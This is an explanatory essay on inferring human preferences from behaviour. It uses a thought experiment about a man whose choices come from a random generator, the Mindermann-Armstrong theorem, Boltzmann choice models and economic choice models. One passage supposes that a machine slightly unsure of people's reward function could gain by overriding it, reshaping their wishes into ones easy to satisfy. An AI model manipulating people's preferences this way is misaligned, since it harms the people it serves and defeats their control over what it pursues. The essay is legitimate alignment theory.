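# Do humans have values, or only behaviour that looks like it? Random choice and the inference of preferences

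## A person whose choices come from a random generator

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists do it when they infer a shopper's tastes from a receipt, and psychologists do it when they ask volunteers to choose between gambles. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because they want machines to serve human wishes without anyone having to write those wishes down, and watching people seems a natural way to learn them. Most of this work assumes that people have fairly stable wishes that exist before a choice and help cause it.

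That assumption can fail. Some choices may come from habit or the wording of a question, and others may be made for no real reason. A thought experiment about a man named John takes this last possibility to its extreme.

### The exchange with Armstrong

John first appeared in a comment under Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), a post of 30 March 2018 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. Armstrong, who works on AI safety, wanted a procedure that would turn the contradictory wants of one person into a single consistent goal for an AI. His running example is someone who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. The AI takes each statement the person might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon", and gives it a weight w between 0 and 100. It also estimates how strongly the statement endorses a given outcome, with a number e between −1 and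 1. In the simplest case it then adds everything up:

goal = (w₁ × e₁ × bacon) + (w₂ × e₂ × slimness)

The weights come from watching the person, who sometimes eats bacon, feels sad about getting heavier, is ashamed of the lapse and takes steps in advance to avoid bacon. If a person has no opinion on a matter, its weight is zero.

The commenter imagined Simple John, who has no values to weigh. A random generator picks his acts, so on any occasion he may sleep, collect flowers or kill cats. Neither John nor anyone else knows this about him. The commenter asked whether an observer, human or AI, would recognise that John has no values, or would build a model of his values to explain and predict what he does. The commenter compared the second outcome to seeing patterns in random noise, and added that a good deal of actual human behaviour might also be random, or as automatic as a reflex.

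The commenter was probably Alexey Turchin, a writer on AI risk who later argued at length against the idea of human values. The comments end with a plan to look for good relations between people and AI that don't require extracting people's values. *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, lists a forthcoming article on that subject.

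Armstrong cited his own theorem that behaviour alone reveals nothing about the values of an agent who may be irrational, so he did not claim that his procedure would work out what lay behind John's behaviour. Any observer has to add assumptions. He thought that in practice the AI would use the assumptions most humans share and project human properties onto John. Because John behaves so little like a proper human, Armstrong expected the AI to have trouble with him and probably settle on something like "crazy basic human".

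An observer with ordinary assumptions would probably conclude that John likes sleep and flowers, and that something is badly wrong with him when it comes to cats. That distinction comes entirely from the observer's knowledge of other people, because John kills cats exactly as often as he sleeps. An observer without that knowledge could just as well decide that John enjoys killing cats, and an AI built to help people get what they want might then help him do it.

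The story also leaves open how much of John's behaviour the generator controls. This matters because Armstrong's procedure relies on shame and regret as well as actions. If the generator also picks John's words and facial expressions, he will talk gibberish and everyone will soon notice something is wrong. If it picks only his activities, he will presumably give reasons for them afterwards, as other people do, though those reasons had no part in the choice. The second reading fits better with the condition that nobody, including John, knows about the generator. It also makes the observer's job harder, because John would sincerely give a false account if asked.

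### Seventy percent coffee

The commenter then defined a preference as a probability distribution over a person's expected choices, for example 70 percent coffee and 30 percent tea at breakfast. Armstrong rejected this definition. For him, a preference is a ranking of possible outcomes, which may also measure how much better one outcome is than another. Because people are not fully rational, their choices do not match the ranking, which makes it hard to recover the ranking from the choices.

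The commenter replied that the mismatch exists only because of how Armstrong defines his terms. To predict the next breakfast, one can extend the pattern of earlier breakfasts without dividing the mind into constant preferences and noise. One could equally describe every person as six feet tall, plus or minus some noise. That description may be useful, but it doesn't mean that a short person's true height is six feet.

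On the narrow point, Armstrong has the better case, because people can choose coffee 70 percent of the time for very different reasons. One drinker always prefers coffee but picks up the wrong tin three mornings in ten. Another wants coffee after a bad night and tea after a good one, and sleeps badly 70 percent of the time. A third likes both and enjoys a change. A fourth, like John, follows a random generator, but one that favours coffee. A café can treat all four alike when deciding how much coffee to order, but a host who wants to please them needs to know how they differ. The first should get coffee every time, the second should be asked how they slept, the third would tire of always getting the same drink, and the fourth would be equally happy with either. A preference can explain how often someone chooses each drink, so it cannot be the same thing as those frequencies.

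The comparison with height still has some force, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever posits the hidden ranking. It fails in one respect, because a drinker who took the wrong tin will usually say so and pour the tea away, while no short man regards his height as a mistake. Armstrong relied on this sort of agreement about what counts as a mistake. He wrote that almost everyone considers anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate) a bias and not something people want, and that almost everyone thinks drink makes people less rational, though it can also free them from other irrationalities such as social phobia. He added that it mattered little to him whether his project discovered preferences or defined them, as long as the result could serve as a goal for an AI. The difference matters a great deal for simple John, because a definition would give him values that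 could not have been discovered.

The dispute depends on a few words, so their meanings need to be fixed. A *preference* is a ranking of options or outcomes that someone proposes to explain choices, not just to restate them. For example, "She prefers coffee" is more informative if it implies that she will cross the road for coffee when the machine breaks down than if it means only that she has been drinking coffee.

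*Values* are the more general and lasting preferences a person is said to hold. Someone who orders decaf tonight expresses a preference, which may come from valuing their health. The same value may also be why they cycle and go to the dentist. Armstrong treats values as a kind of preference, and thinks a person's own preferences about their preferences determine which ones count as values. When the commenter asked whether human values had an agreed definition, Armstrong answered that of course they did not.

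Preferences are *coherent* if they fit one stable ranking, with no cycles and no reversals when only the wording changes. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee has cyclic preferences. Armstrong's post gives an example of a reversal caused by wording. A person who has never thought about liposuction hears a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by..." and opposes it, but would have supported it if the description had begun "efficient people can optimise by...". Turchin and Denkenberger report another of his examples, a person who does not want to live past a hundred but who will, each year, want to live until the next.

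A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. For example, coffee might get 2, tea 1 and going without 0. No such numbers exist for the drinker whose preferences form a cycle, because coffee would need a higher number than itself. Utility functions have problems even for people without such cycles, according to Kaj Sotala, one of the researchers Turchin and Denkenberger cover. He objects that they represent inner conflict and changing values poorly, and that they ignore what the person experiences.

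*Noise* is variation in choices that does not depend on what the options are worth to the chooser. Simple John's choices are all noise. Pressing the wrong button on a vending machine by accident is also noise. Switching to iced tea in a heatwave is not noise if iced tea is worth more to the drinker on a hot day, though the switch may look random to an observer who doesn't know the temperature.

### Three questions in one story

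The comment about John asks at least three things together, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

The commenter asked Armstrong whether an observer can detect that values are absent, and Armstrong's theorem bears on that question. Even without the theorem, short records are misleading. Suppose an observer watches simple John make nine choices. He will choose each activity three times in only 1,680 of the 19,683 possible sequences, or less than 9 percent. In all the others, he will seem to favour something. Longer records correct this error, but they don't distinguish John from a man who is exactly indifferent between sleep, flowers and cats and lets chance break the tie. Unlike John, that man has a preference, which ranks the three activities equally. The two might behave differently if somebody offered a hundred pounds for every afternoon spent asleep. The indifferent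 man, if he cares about money at all, would sleep every afternoon, while John would go on sleeping one time in three. An observer who has seen only the original three options can't tell which man it is.

The story stipulates that John has a random generator and no values, so there is a fact for an observer to detect. No stipulation settles whether there is such a fact about real people. Turchin and Denkenberger place theories of human values on a spectrum from internalist to behaviourist. At the internalist end, values exist hidden in the brain, whether or not anyone can read them. At the behaviourist end, they appear only in what people do, such as choosing or approving. An internalist can say that an observer who credits John with values is mistaken. This is harder for a strict behaviourist to say, because on that view a good enough description of what John does would be all there is to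 know about his values.

Whether behaviour can reveal a person's values is easily confused with whether the person has any. Turchin and Denkenberger quote Armstrong as writing elsewhere that neither humans nor any other agents have values unless one makes strong assumptions about their rationality. Taken literally, that goes well beyond a limit on what behaviour can reveal. In *All of avturchin's Comments + Replies*, the forum's collection of Turchin's remarks, Turchin suggests dissolving the idea of human values altogether. Gordon Worley, another AI safety researcher, replies that humans still identify something as values that they care about, so he expects some real phenomenon there.

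**Are real people like John?** Someone who chose everything at random, including whether to eat or step off the kerb, would be dead within days. The serious claim is that people choose at random some of the time. Perhaps they resemble John when they pick a jam or tick a box in a questionnaire, but not when a child is ill. Researchers would have to measure how much behaviour is random and whether it includes the choices people care about most. Reflexes, which the commenter also mentions, are a different case because they are regular but don't reflect a preference. A knee jerks every time the doctor's hammer hits it, yet nobody infers that the patient wanted to kick.

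### Three versions of John

Choices can be random in different ways, and only some of them leave John without values. In the original story, the odds appear to be equal and the generator runs afresh on every occasion, so John's choice on Monday doesn't help predict his choice on Tuesday. Over 300 choices, he will do each of the three things about 100 times, usually between 84 and 116.

Weighted John has a generator with fixed but unequal odds, say 60 percent flowers, 30 percent sleep and 10 percent cats. His 300 choices come to roughly 180, 90 and 30. This looks much more like a man with tastes, and he does have preferences under the commenter's definition, by which a preference is just a distribution of choices. He has none under the definition used here, because his odds are a fact about the generator and would not change if flowers gave him a rash or somebody paid him to sleep. He is the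 harder case for an observer because his record supports good predictions. Anyone who bets on flowers every day will win about 60 percent of the time, and may well conclude that they understand John.

Now suppose the generator ran only once, when John was a small child, and drew a ranking of the three activities. Each of the six possible orders was equally likely, and he got flowers first, sleep second and cats last. He has kept to that order ever since. If the garden gate is locked, he goes round by the lane to pick flowers, and in January, when there are none to pick, he sleeps. This John has a preference, because the ranking explains what he does, even in circumstances he had never met when it was drawn. An observer who works out the ranking has learned something true about him. Chance determined which ranking he got, but his choices since then have followed that ranking without any further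 draws.

A preference can have an accidental origin and still be a preference; otherwise hardly anyone would have one. People do not choose their genes, parents or first language, and many support the football club of the town where they happened to be born, yet their disappointment when it loses is real. Evidence that people acquired their tastes by luck therefore does not make them like simple John. For that, chance would have to enter at the moment of choice. It does matter, however, whether the childhood draw fixed a ranking or an act. If it had fixed an act, so that John went out to pick flowers every morning, even in January when there were none, he would have a routine, and the observer would again be wrong to call it a preference.

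## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

The theorem Armstrong cited in his answer about simple John applies equally to an agent whose every move an observer can predict, so it does not depend on randomness. Armstrong's example of such an agent is a machine whose whole program fits in a few sentences.

### A machine with two buttons and a switch

The machine can press button 0 or button 1. It presses one of them each turn, starting with 0. A third button, X, is out of its reach, but an outsider may press it. Each press of X makes the machine switch between 0 and 1. After a fixed number of turns, the machine shuts down.

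One could say that the machine wants to press button 0 and that X forces it to act against its wishes. One could also say that it wants to press button 1 and that X frees it from an obligation to press button 0. Or perhaps it always wants to press the button it is pressing, and X changes which one it enjoys. Suppose it runs for 100 turns and the outsider presses X once, after turn 40. The machine scores 40 if only button 0 counts, 60 if only button 1 counts, and 100 if X changes its tastes.

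These accounts all fit everything the machine will ever do, but they imply different ways of treating it. If the machine wants button 0, someone who wished it well would keep X from being pressed. If it wants button 1, they would press X once at the start and then keep it from being pressed again. If X changes what the machine wants, they would have no reason to do either. The program is all there is to examine, and it doesn't settle which account is right.

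Drugs or propaganda may make a person act quite differently, but their behaviour alone won't show whether they have new wishes or can no longer follow their old ones.

### Rewards, planners and policies

The general result comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper by Mindermann and Armstrong for the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which means computing a reward function from observed behaviour.

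A *policy* π is the full rule for what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function* R represents what the agent wants by giving every combination of situation and act a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases, forgetfulness and errors. If p(R) = π, the planner and the reward function are *compatible* with the policy.

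If a father keeps losing at chess to his small daughter, he may want to win but play badly, or he may play fairly well but want her to win. Either combination of goal and skill produces the same moves.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows the person's policy completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further watching would add nothing.

Their policies are deterministic, so the same situation always leads to the same act. This rules out real chance, but a footnote allows for pseudo-random policies, and a "situation" may include the whole history. John's generator can therefore be a program, like the one that shuffles songs on a phone, that calculates an act from the date and time. Let J(t) be the act it picks at time t. An observer who knew J completely could predict that John would kill cats at four o'clock on the third of March,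 but would still not know that a generator was responsible.

### Any reward fits any policy

Mindermann and Armstrong call the central proof trivial. Take any policy and any reward function, and a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it is given. This planner and the chosen reward are together compatible with the policy. So no behaviour, however well observed, rules out any reward function. A passion for learning Portuguese fits everything John does, and it also fits everything a devoted nurse does if we assume she is bad enough at pursuing it.

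Specialists already knew that behaviour leaves some things open. Values of 2 for coffee and 1 for tea lead to the same choices as 20 and 10, but this does no harm because the ranking is the same. A man who walks to work may like walking or may dislike the bus, and an observer can find out which by seeing whether he still walks in a town that also has trams. This works only if he is good at getting what he wants. If he might be bad at it, his boarding a tram proves little, since he could be a keen walker who boards trams by mistake. Watching him in more towns does not solve the problem, because some planner (a way of turning values into actions) will always make his behaviour consistent with a love of walking.

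The same gap appears when the observer works with probabilities. To calculate how well a reward function R accounts for a policy π, one has to add up over all the planners the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term, P(p), is the probability of each planner before any observation. We can't compute the sum without it, and we can't get it by watching the person. Mindermann and Armstrong treat this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is without a further premise.

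A cautious helper might hope to manage without knowing the true reward, by choosing a plan that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. The paper measures the cost of a poor plan by its *regret*, the best score possible under the true reward minus the score that the plan achieves. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved a theorem about corrupted reward signals in 2017, and it carries over to this case. For every plan π that the helper might follow,

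max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Under some reward function, the plan's regret is at least half the worst regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

The half comes from pairing each reward function with its opposite. Suppose plans can score from −10 to 10 under R, so the worst possible regret is 20. A plan that scores 4 under R scores −4 under −R, where the best possible score is also 10. Its regret is 6 if R is the true reward and 14 if −R is. A plan that scores 0 has a regret of 10 in both cases, and no plan can have a regret below 10 in both.

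The bound concerns the worst case, so helpers may usually do better. The worst case may come from a reward function that nobody would take seriously, such as a wish to be locked out of one's own house. But taking some wishes less seriously than others already requires an assumption about people.

### Three descriptions of John

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is not enough to infer a person's values from behaviour. Scientists in every field share this preference, which assumes nothing about people in particular, and it usually overcomes theorems of the kind just described. But from any policy, Mindermann and Armstrong build three odd pairs that are compatible with that policy, and all three are simple.

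In the *indifferent* pair, John's reward function is R(t, a) = 0 for every act a at every time t, and the planner returns J for any reward function. Under this pair, John wants nothing and does whatever the generator picks.

The *greedy* pair rewards John for whatever he does. Its reward is R(t, a) = 1 if a = J(t) and 0 otherwise, and its planner takes the act with the highest immediate reward. When the generator picks sleep on Tuesday afternoon, sleep is worth 1 while flowers and cats are worth 0. When it picks cats on Wednesday, cats are worth 1. Under this pair, John is perfectly rational because he always takes the act with the highest reward.

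The *double negative* reverses both parts of the greedy pair. The reward R(t, a) is −1 if a = J(t) and 0 otherwise, and the planner takes the act with the lowest reward. On this account, John hates whatever he is about to do, and does it because he hates it.

The indifferent pair is true of John, although few people would accept it as a description of anyone they know. He has no wishes, and he would act the same way if he had some. The correct account of him is therefore one of countless accounts that fit his behaviour, and even an observer who knows J completely cannot tell from it which one is correct. An observer who dismisses the indifferent pair as absurd will probably be right about the nurse and wrong about John.

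A machine built to help John would act differently under each account. Under the indifferent account, it could do nothing for him, since no outcome is worth more to him than any other. Under the greedy account, it would hold the cat for him on Wednesday. Under the double-negative account, it would lock him in his room and then intervene there too.

### What the authors prove about simplicity

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a complete description of something. In every compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Each of the three odd pairs consists of the policy and a short instruction, such as "ignore the input and do this", so its complexity is within a small constant of the simplest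 pair's.

If a planner p and a reward function R together fit someone's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p is a planner that treats each reward function as its negative. The second description is only two minus signs longer, so it is about as simple as the first. For example, the behaviour of a nurse whose patients recover is equally compatible with her wanting them to recover and being good at her job, or wanting them dead and being so bad at achieving this that they recover.

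Both proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language could be designed so that the sensible account of the nurse is the single character 0. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account, the one ordinary human judgement would endorse, is much more complex than the odd ones. They call their arguments for this mostly qualitative. One argument is that a sensible account has to put a figure on every bias. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers would have to include how much of each offer came from the digits.

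Another argument is that such accounts depend on who gives them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In an older study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a sensible account must contain information that is not in the policy. They add that people have looked for a simple recipe for thousands of years without success, which they consider suggestive but not proof.

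Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In the longer version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also count running time. The greedy pair would be slow if its planner had to run the whole policy again for each act it considers. But if the planner can read the program that computes the reward, it can recognise what the program does and run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as some people had suggested, excludes all three odd pairs. It still allows mixtures, such as a John who wants nothing on weekdays and at weekends wants to do whatever he does.

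### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected that the same reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists also explain events with a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions. One could instead start with an empty void and add a law that makes everything happen exactly as it did, or make the whole of history the initial condition and add a law that does nothing. By the reasoning above, both pairs are almost as simple as the simplest one. So if this prevents us from using simplicity to identify people's wishes, we can't use it to identify the laws of physics either. Kokotajlo allowed that this might be true, but he expected most philosophers of science to find the argument unconvincing, including those who already believe its conclusion.

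He also attacked the conjecture directly, suggesting that the sensible pair may be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, because people really do act on their wishes with certain characteristic errors. The shortest program for the policy would then contain the sensible pair, and each odd pair would be that program plus a few extra symbols. Mindermann and Armstrong's results would still hold, but a strict search for the simplest pair would find the right one. The sensible pair's complexity is no objection, since human behaviour is complex and any way of generating it will be too.

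Kokotajlo gave the example of a man who donates little to charity, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective causes. He might care about the poor and have a separate excuse for each of these facts. Or he might want his friends to think he cares, which would explain all three. Most people would choose the second explanation, and they seem to be using Occam's razor.

A commenter thought that physics probably runs on simple laws that work from any starting point, but would be astonished if humans had a reward in their heads that they try to maximise and that drives their behaviour. If they have none, the shortest program for a person's behaviour need not divide into a planner and a reward function. Kokotajlo came close to agreeing. He suspected that a better science of the mind would find many components, and that people would then argue about which of them an AI should serve and which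 it should improve on. Partly for that reason, he thought Occam's razor was probably insufficient after all, although he still considered the paper's argument for this weak.

Armstrong replied that the division into planner and reward function is an observer's choice, not a natural fact about the world. The observer makes it either to predict someone or, as in Armstrong's own project, to find out what would satisfy them. He also pointed out that the sensible pair gives the size of the person's error in each situation, while the indifferent and greedy pairs put it at zero everywhere and the double negative puts it at one point everywhere. A program that produces both the behaviour and a long, irregular list of errors should be longer than one that produces only the behaviour, unless some simple rule derives the errors from the behaviour.

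Kokotajlo thought that this argument assumed what it was meant to prove. If wishes and errors together generate the behaviour, the shortest program for the behaviour already includes the errors. Armstrong conceded that a simple rule might exist, but he thought that nobody having found one was evidence that none exists.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contains his best answer to the comparison with physics. In it, he imagines invisible angels pushing every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could detect them, and including them in the theory wouldn't change its predictions. Two accounts of a person's wishes can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other. A commenter under the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee and doesn't take heroin. Drinking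 coffee may be a mistake, if he would rather manage without it, or avoiding heroin may be, since once he had tried it he would behave like someone who wants it.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture is unproved, but his alternative is fragile even if it is correct. Suppose the nurse's real wishes and skills are the simplest explanation of what she does. The explanation on which she wants her patients dead is only two minus signs longer, so a change of programming language could make it the shorter one. Physicists can ignore a margin that small for the same reason they can ignore the angels, but a machine that will be looking after the patients can't.

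Choosing the simplest explanation would work quite well for John. The shortest program for his behaviour is presumably the generator itself, and the indifferent pair is barely longer. But the indifferent pair is also barely longer than the shortest program for the nurse's policy.

### Looking inside

So far the observer has seen only what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to ask whether seeing how people decide would help. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win the hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, having judged from his manner that he must have the tens. She would be trying to win the hand in the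 first case and lose it in the second, but she calls in both.

Anyone who read Alice's decision procedure could tell the two versions of her apart, provided that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really was that. One version estimates this chance from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

In a comment on Armstrong's (2020) post *Learning human preferences*, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of someone's brain would help identify their preferences. He guessed that it wouldn't without a further function that turned the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong took up the question in a sequel, also called *Learning human preferences*, which starts from "black-box" knowledge, meaning knowledge of the full policy. Knowledge of the internal parts and their connections goes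 further, but an observer would also need to know what each part does. Deciding that a circuit holds a wish and not a belief or a habit takes the same kind of judgement as deciding that the father's losing move was an error. There may also be no circuit that the word "wish" properly describes.

An observer who looked inside John's head would still learn a lot. They would find a generator that takes in the date and time, and nothing that carries information about cats, flowers or sleep to the point where the choice is made. The greedy pair would still fit these findings. But its reward function only restates what John does, whereas a preference has to explain choices. That is a good reason to reject the greedy pair, though it rests on a definition of preference rather than on anything in John's head.

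### What normative assumptions would add

People judge one another's wishes all the time, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share premises they did not learn from observation. These premises, which Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*, are about what counts as an error and what counts as a wish. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the Boltzmann choice rule, by which people choose better options more often, though not always. Mindermann and Armstrong think this assumption is too strong, because human errors are often systematic, and under the rule a mistake that someone keeps repeating looks like a preference.

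Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples might be enough. Programmers could tell a machine that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that they often fail to think of things they have never seen done. The machine would use these examples to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias, and could then learn from psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia. Without the examples, those texts are only more behaviour to interpret. A machine that assumes everyone is always rational can treat a confession of weakness like a dishonest politician's speech, as words that served some purpose.

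He also describes how this could fail. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste, closer than it is to some other biases, and the brain often reuses the same machinery for different jobs. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, draw on disgust. If preferences and biases overlap like this, the machine's categories may match human judgement on the labelled cases but go badly wrong elsewhere. More examples would only slightly widen the range of cases it gets right. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, since the machine wouldn't be reasoning incorrectly.

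The commenter Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Many biases affect the two differently, so a gap between them may point to a bias. For example, people are more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. This comparison could reduce the number of labels, but the observer still needs a reason to trust the approval more than the act. The same applies to AI training methods that ask people to judge a system's output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the theorem among its reasons for saying that demonstrations don't reliably identify rewards, and treats feedback as a way around some of the difficulties. But answers and ratings are also behaviour, and a policy that includes them fits as many reward functions as one that doesn't.

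Normative assumptions also determine what counts as interference. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an advertisement that makes people buy something, which raises the same question as button X. It may have told them about a product they wanted, or it may have manipulated them. They say that a machine *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own policy serves that reward badly. This definition cannot be applied until somebody has settled what the reward function is. A machine that is slightly unsure of the reward function may even gain by overriding it. If there is a small chance that the altered wishes would be genuine, the machine can do well by its own estimate by giving people wishes that are very easy to satisfy.

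John is a problem for all such assumptions. The premise that people are at least weakly rational is true of the nurse, and probably of the father at the chessboard, so an observer who starts from it has a fair chance of understanding them. An observer who applies it to John will certainly be wrong, because it excludes the indifferent pair. But an observer who drops the premise to account for John will need some other way to tell a person who has no wishes from one who has wishes but pursues them badly.

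## What a standard choice model reads into random choices

Researchers who infer wishes from choices usually turn the premise that people are at least weakly rational into a formula, the Boltzmann choice rule:

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b))

R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every option, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how reliably reward guides the choice. When β is very large, the person almost always takes the option with the highest reward, and when β is 0, all the options are equally likely, whatever their rewards. Psychologists call the formula Luce's rule, and economists call it the logit model. The version for two options is called the Bradley-Terry model, and developers of language models fit it to people's comparisons of two responses.

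Inference runs the rule backwards. Dividing the probabilities of two options and taking the logarithm gives

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (R(a) − R(b))

An observer who knows how often someone chose each option can therefore calculate how much more one option is worth than another. The calculation gives an answer whenever the person chose each option at least once, even if rewards did not affect the choices.

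### Fitting the rule to John

Simple John picks flowers, sleep and cats equally often, so the left-hand side is 0 for every pair. Either the three rewards are equal, or β is 0 and the rewards could be anything. The second reading is closer to the truth, since nothing John might value affects what he does. But researchers usually assume that β is positive when they apply the rule. The rewards must then be equal, which would mean that John is exactly indifferent between the three activities.

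Now suppose weighted John chooses flowers 50 percent of the time, sleep 30 percent and killing cats 20 percent. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that he values flowers ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 more than sleep, and sleep ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 more than killing cats. At β = 2 both gaps are half as large. At β = −1, which describes someone who tends to take what he likes least, the gaps keep their size but the order reverses, so the observer infers that killing cats is his favourite activity. Rewards don't influence weighted John, and only β = 0 represents such a chooser. But the observer can't choose β = 0 this time, because it predicts equal odds.

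A noisily rational man who values flowers at 0.92, sleep at 0.41 and cats at 0, and who follows the rule with β = 1, would choose with the same odds as weighted John. We couldn't tell the two apart from these records. More generally, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that any policy that gives every act some chance of happening fits the rule under some reward function.

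Taking away an option may not separate them either. If the garden gate is locked, John's generator might draw again until it picks sleep or cats. He would then sleep 60 percent of the time. The rule predicts the same, because it assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on a third.

The error matters most when a machine acts on the result. A machine that has fitted rewards to John's choices and tries to maximise them will give him flowers every day rather than half the time.

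### Thirty choices and three hundred

Observers seldom know a person's odds and have to estimate them from counts. Suppose that simple John, whose odds are equal, makes 30 choices and happens to pick flowers 14 times, sleep 9 times and cats 7 times. Under the rule, flowers look twice as attractive as cats, with a reward gap of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at β = 1.

A chi-square test shows how little this means. With equal odds, one expects 10 of each, so the statistic is

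(4² + 1² + 3²) / 10 = 2.6

With equal odds, about 27 percent of simple Johns would produce a value at least this large after 30 choices, and so would seem to have tastes at least this strong, though not the same tastes. The usual 95 percent interval for flowers' lead over cats runs from −0.21 to 1.60, so cats might be ahead.

If 300 choices split in the same shares (140, 90 and 70), the statistic would be 26, and equal odds would produce a split that lopsided with a probability of about 0.000002. The observer could safely conclude that the odds are unequal. But the test only compares John with a generator that gives equal odds, so it can't distinguish a John who uses a weighted generator from a man who loves flowers.

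When the odds are nearly equal, a very small change in the record can reverse the inferred ranking. If John picks flowers 101 times and cats 99 times, the model ranks flowers higher, but if two of his flower picks had been cats, it would rank cats higher. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a more general result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Under the Boltzmann rule, or any other rule that makes behaviour change continuously with reward, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be even roughly right, however small the error in the observed policy.

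### Where the noise enters

Economists often derive the rule by adding a random error to the worth of each option and assuming that the person picks the option with the highest total. They can then use the rule to estimate a single trait, such as how much someone dislikes risk. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that using the rule this way can contradict the meaning of the trait.

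Apesteguia and Ballester (2015, working-paper version) consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A common formula sets the utility of m dollars at m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means a stronger dislike of risk. Anyone with ω below 0.19 prefers the gamble. The chance of taking the gamble should fall as ω rises, but in the standard model it falls only until ω reaches 0.75, then starts to rise. This happens because a high ω shrinks all the utilities towards zero while the random error stays the same size, so chance increasingly affects the choice.

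The same choice share can therefore fit two quite different people. By this formula, someone who takes the gamble a quarter of the time has an ω of about 0.48 or 1.20. The gamble is worth roughly $2.90 to them in the first case and $1.30 in the second.

Simple John would take the gamble half the time. At any positive β, that share implies that the gamble and the $5 are worth the same to him, which puts his estimated ω at 0.19. If the experimenter lowers the certain amount to $2, John still takes the gamble half the time, and his estimated ω rises to about 0.72. He looks much more cautious, although only the offer has changed. An economist who used many different gambles could notice that no single ω fits them all and conclude that β is close to 0, but one gamble isn't enough to show this.

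Apesteguia and Ballester recommend treating the trait itself as random, so that a person is sometimes more cautious and sometimes less. In this *random parameter model*, the chance of taking the gamble always falls as ω rises. They applied both models to choices that 253 people made in an earlier experiment. The standard model gave an average ω of 0.66, and the random parameter model gave 0.75. For the most cautious participants, the figures were 1.46 and 1.87.

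Patience has the same problem in theory. One example compares two incomes of $15,000 a year, one with a payment of $20,000 in year 5 and the other with $21,000 in year 10. Once impatience passes a certain level, the standard model predicts that more impatient people will choose the later payment more often. In practice this made little difference to the two estimates of impatience, which were 0.27 and 0.26, because experiments rarely offer payments so far apart.

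The random parameter model gives the word "cautious" a more sensible meaning, but that doesn't show that people's caution fluctuates. The economist has to decide where noise enters the model before estimating anything, and for the most cautious participants that decision changed the estimate by almost 30 percent.

### A nearly correct model of the person

Nobody expects the Boltzmann rule to describe people exactly, so it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred rewards become useless. The 2022 paper by Skalse and Abate shows that the rule still identifies the best acts if the person takes every act occasionally and the best ones most often. A drinker who wants coffee every day but picks up the wrong tin three mornings in ten meets this condition. A wrong value of β is also harmless as long as it is positive, because it changes the size of the gaps between rewards but not their order.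 By contrast, the assumption that people always choose optimally leaves no room for error.

A small error about a person's patience can lead to a large error about their preferences. Models of behaviour over time represent patience with a discount factor γ, which sets how much a reward tomorrow counts compared with the same reward today. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that an observer with almost the right γ would infer almost the right preferences, but in 2024 they found that nothing guarantees this, however small the error in γ. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike, the distance between the true and the inferred function can be 0.5 or more, at which point the two are nearly unrelated.

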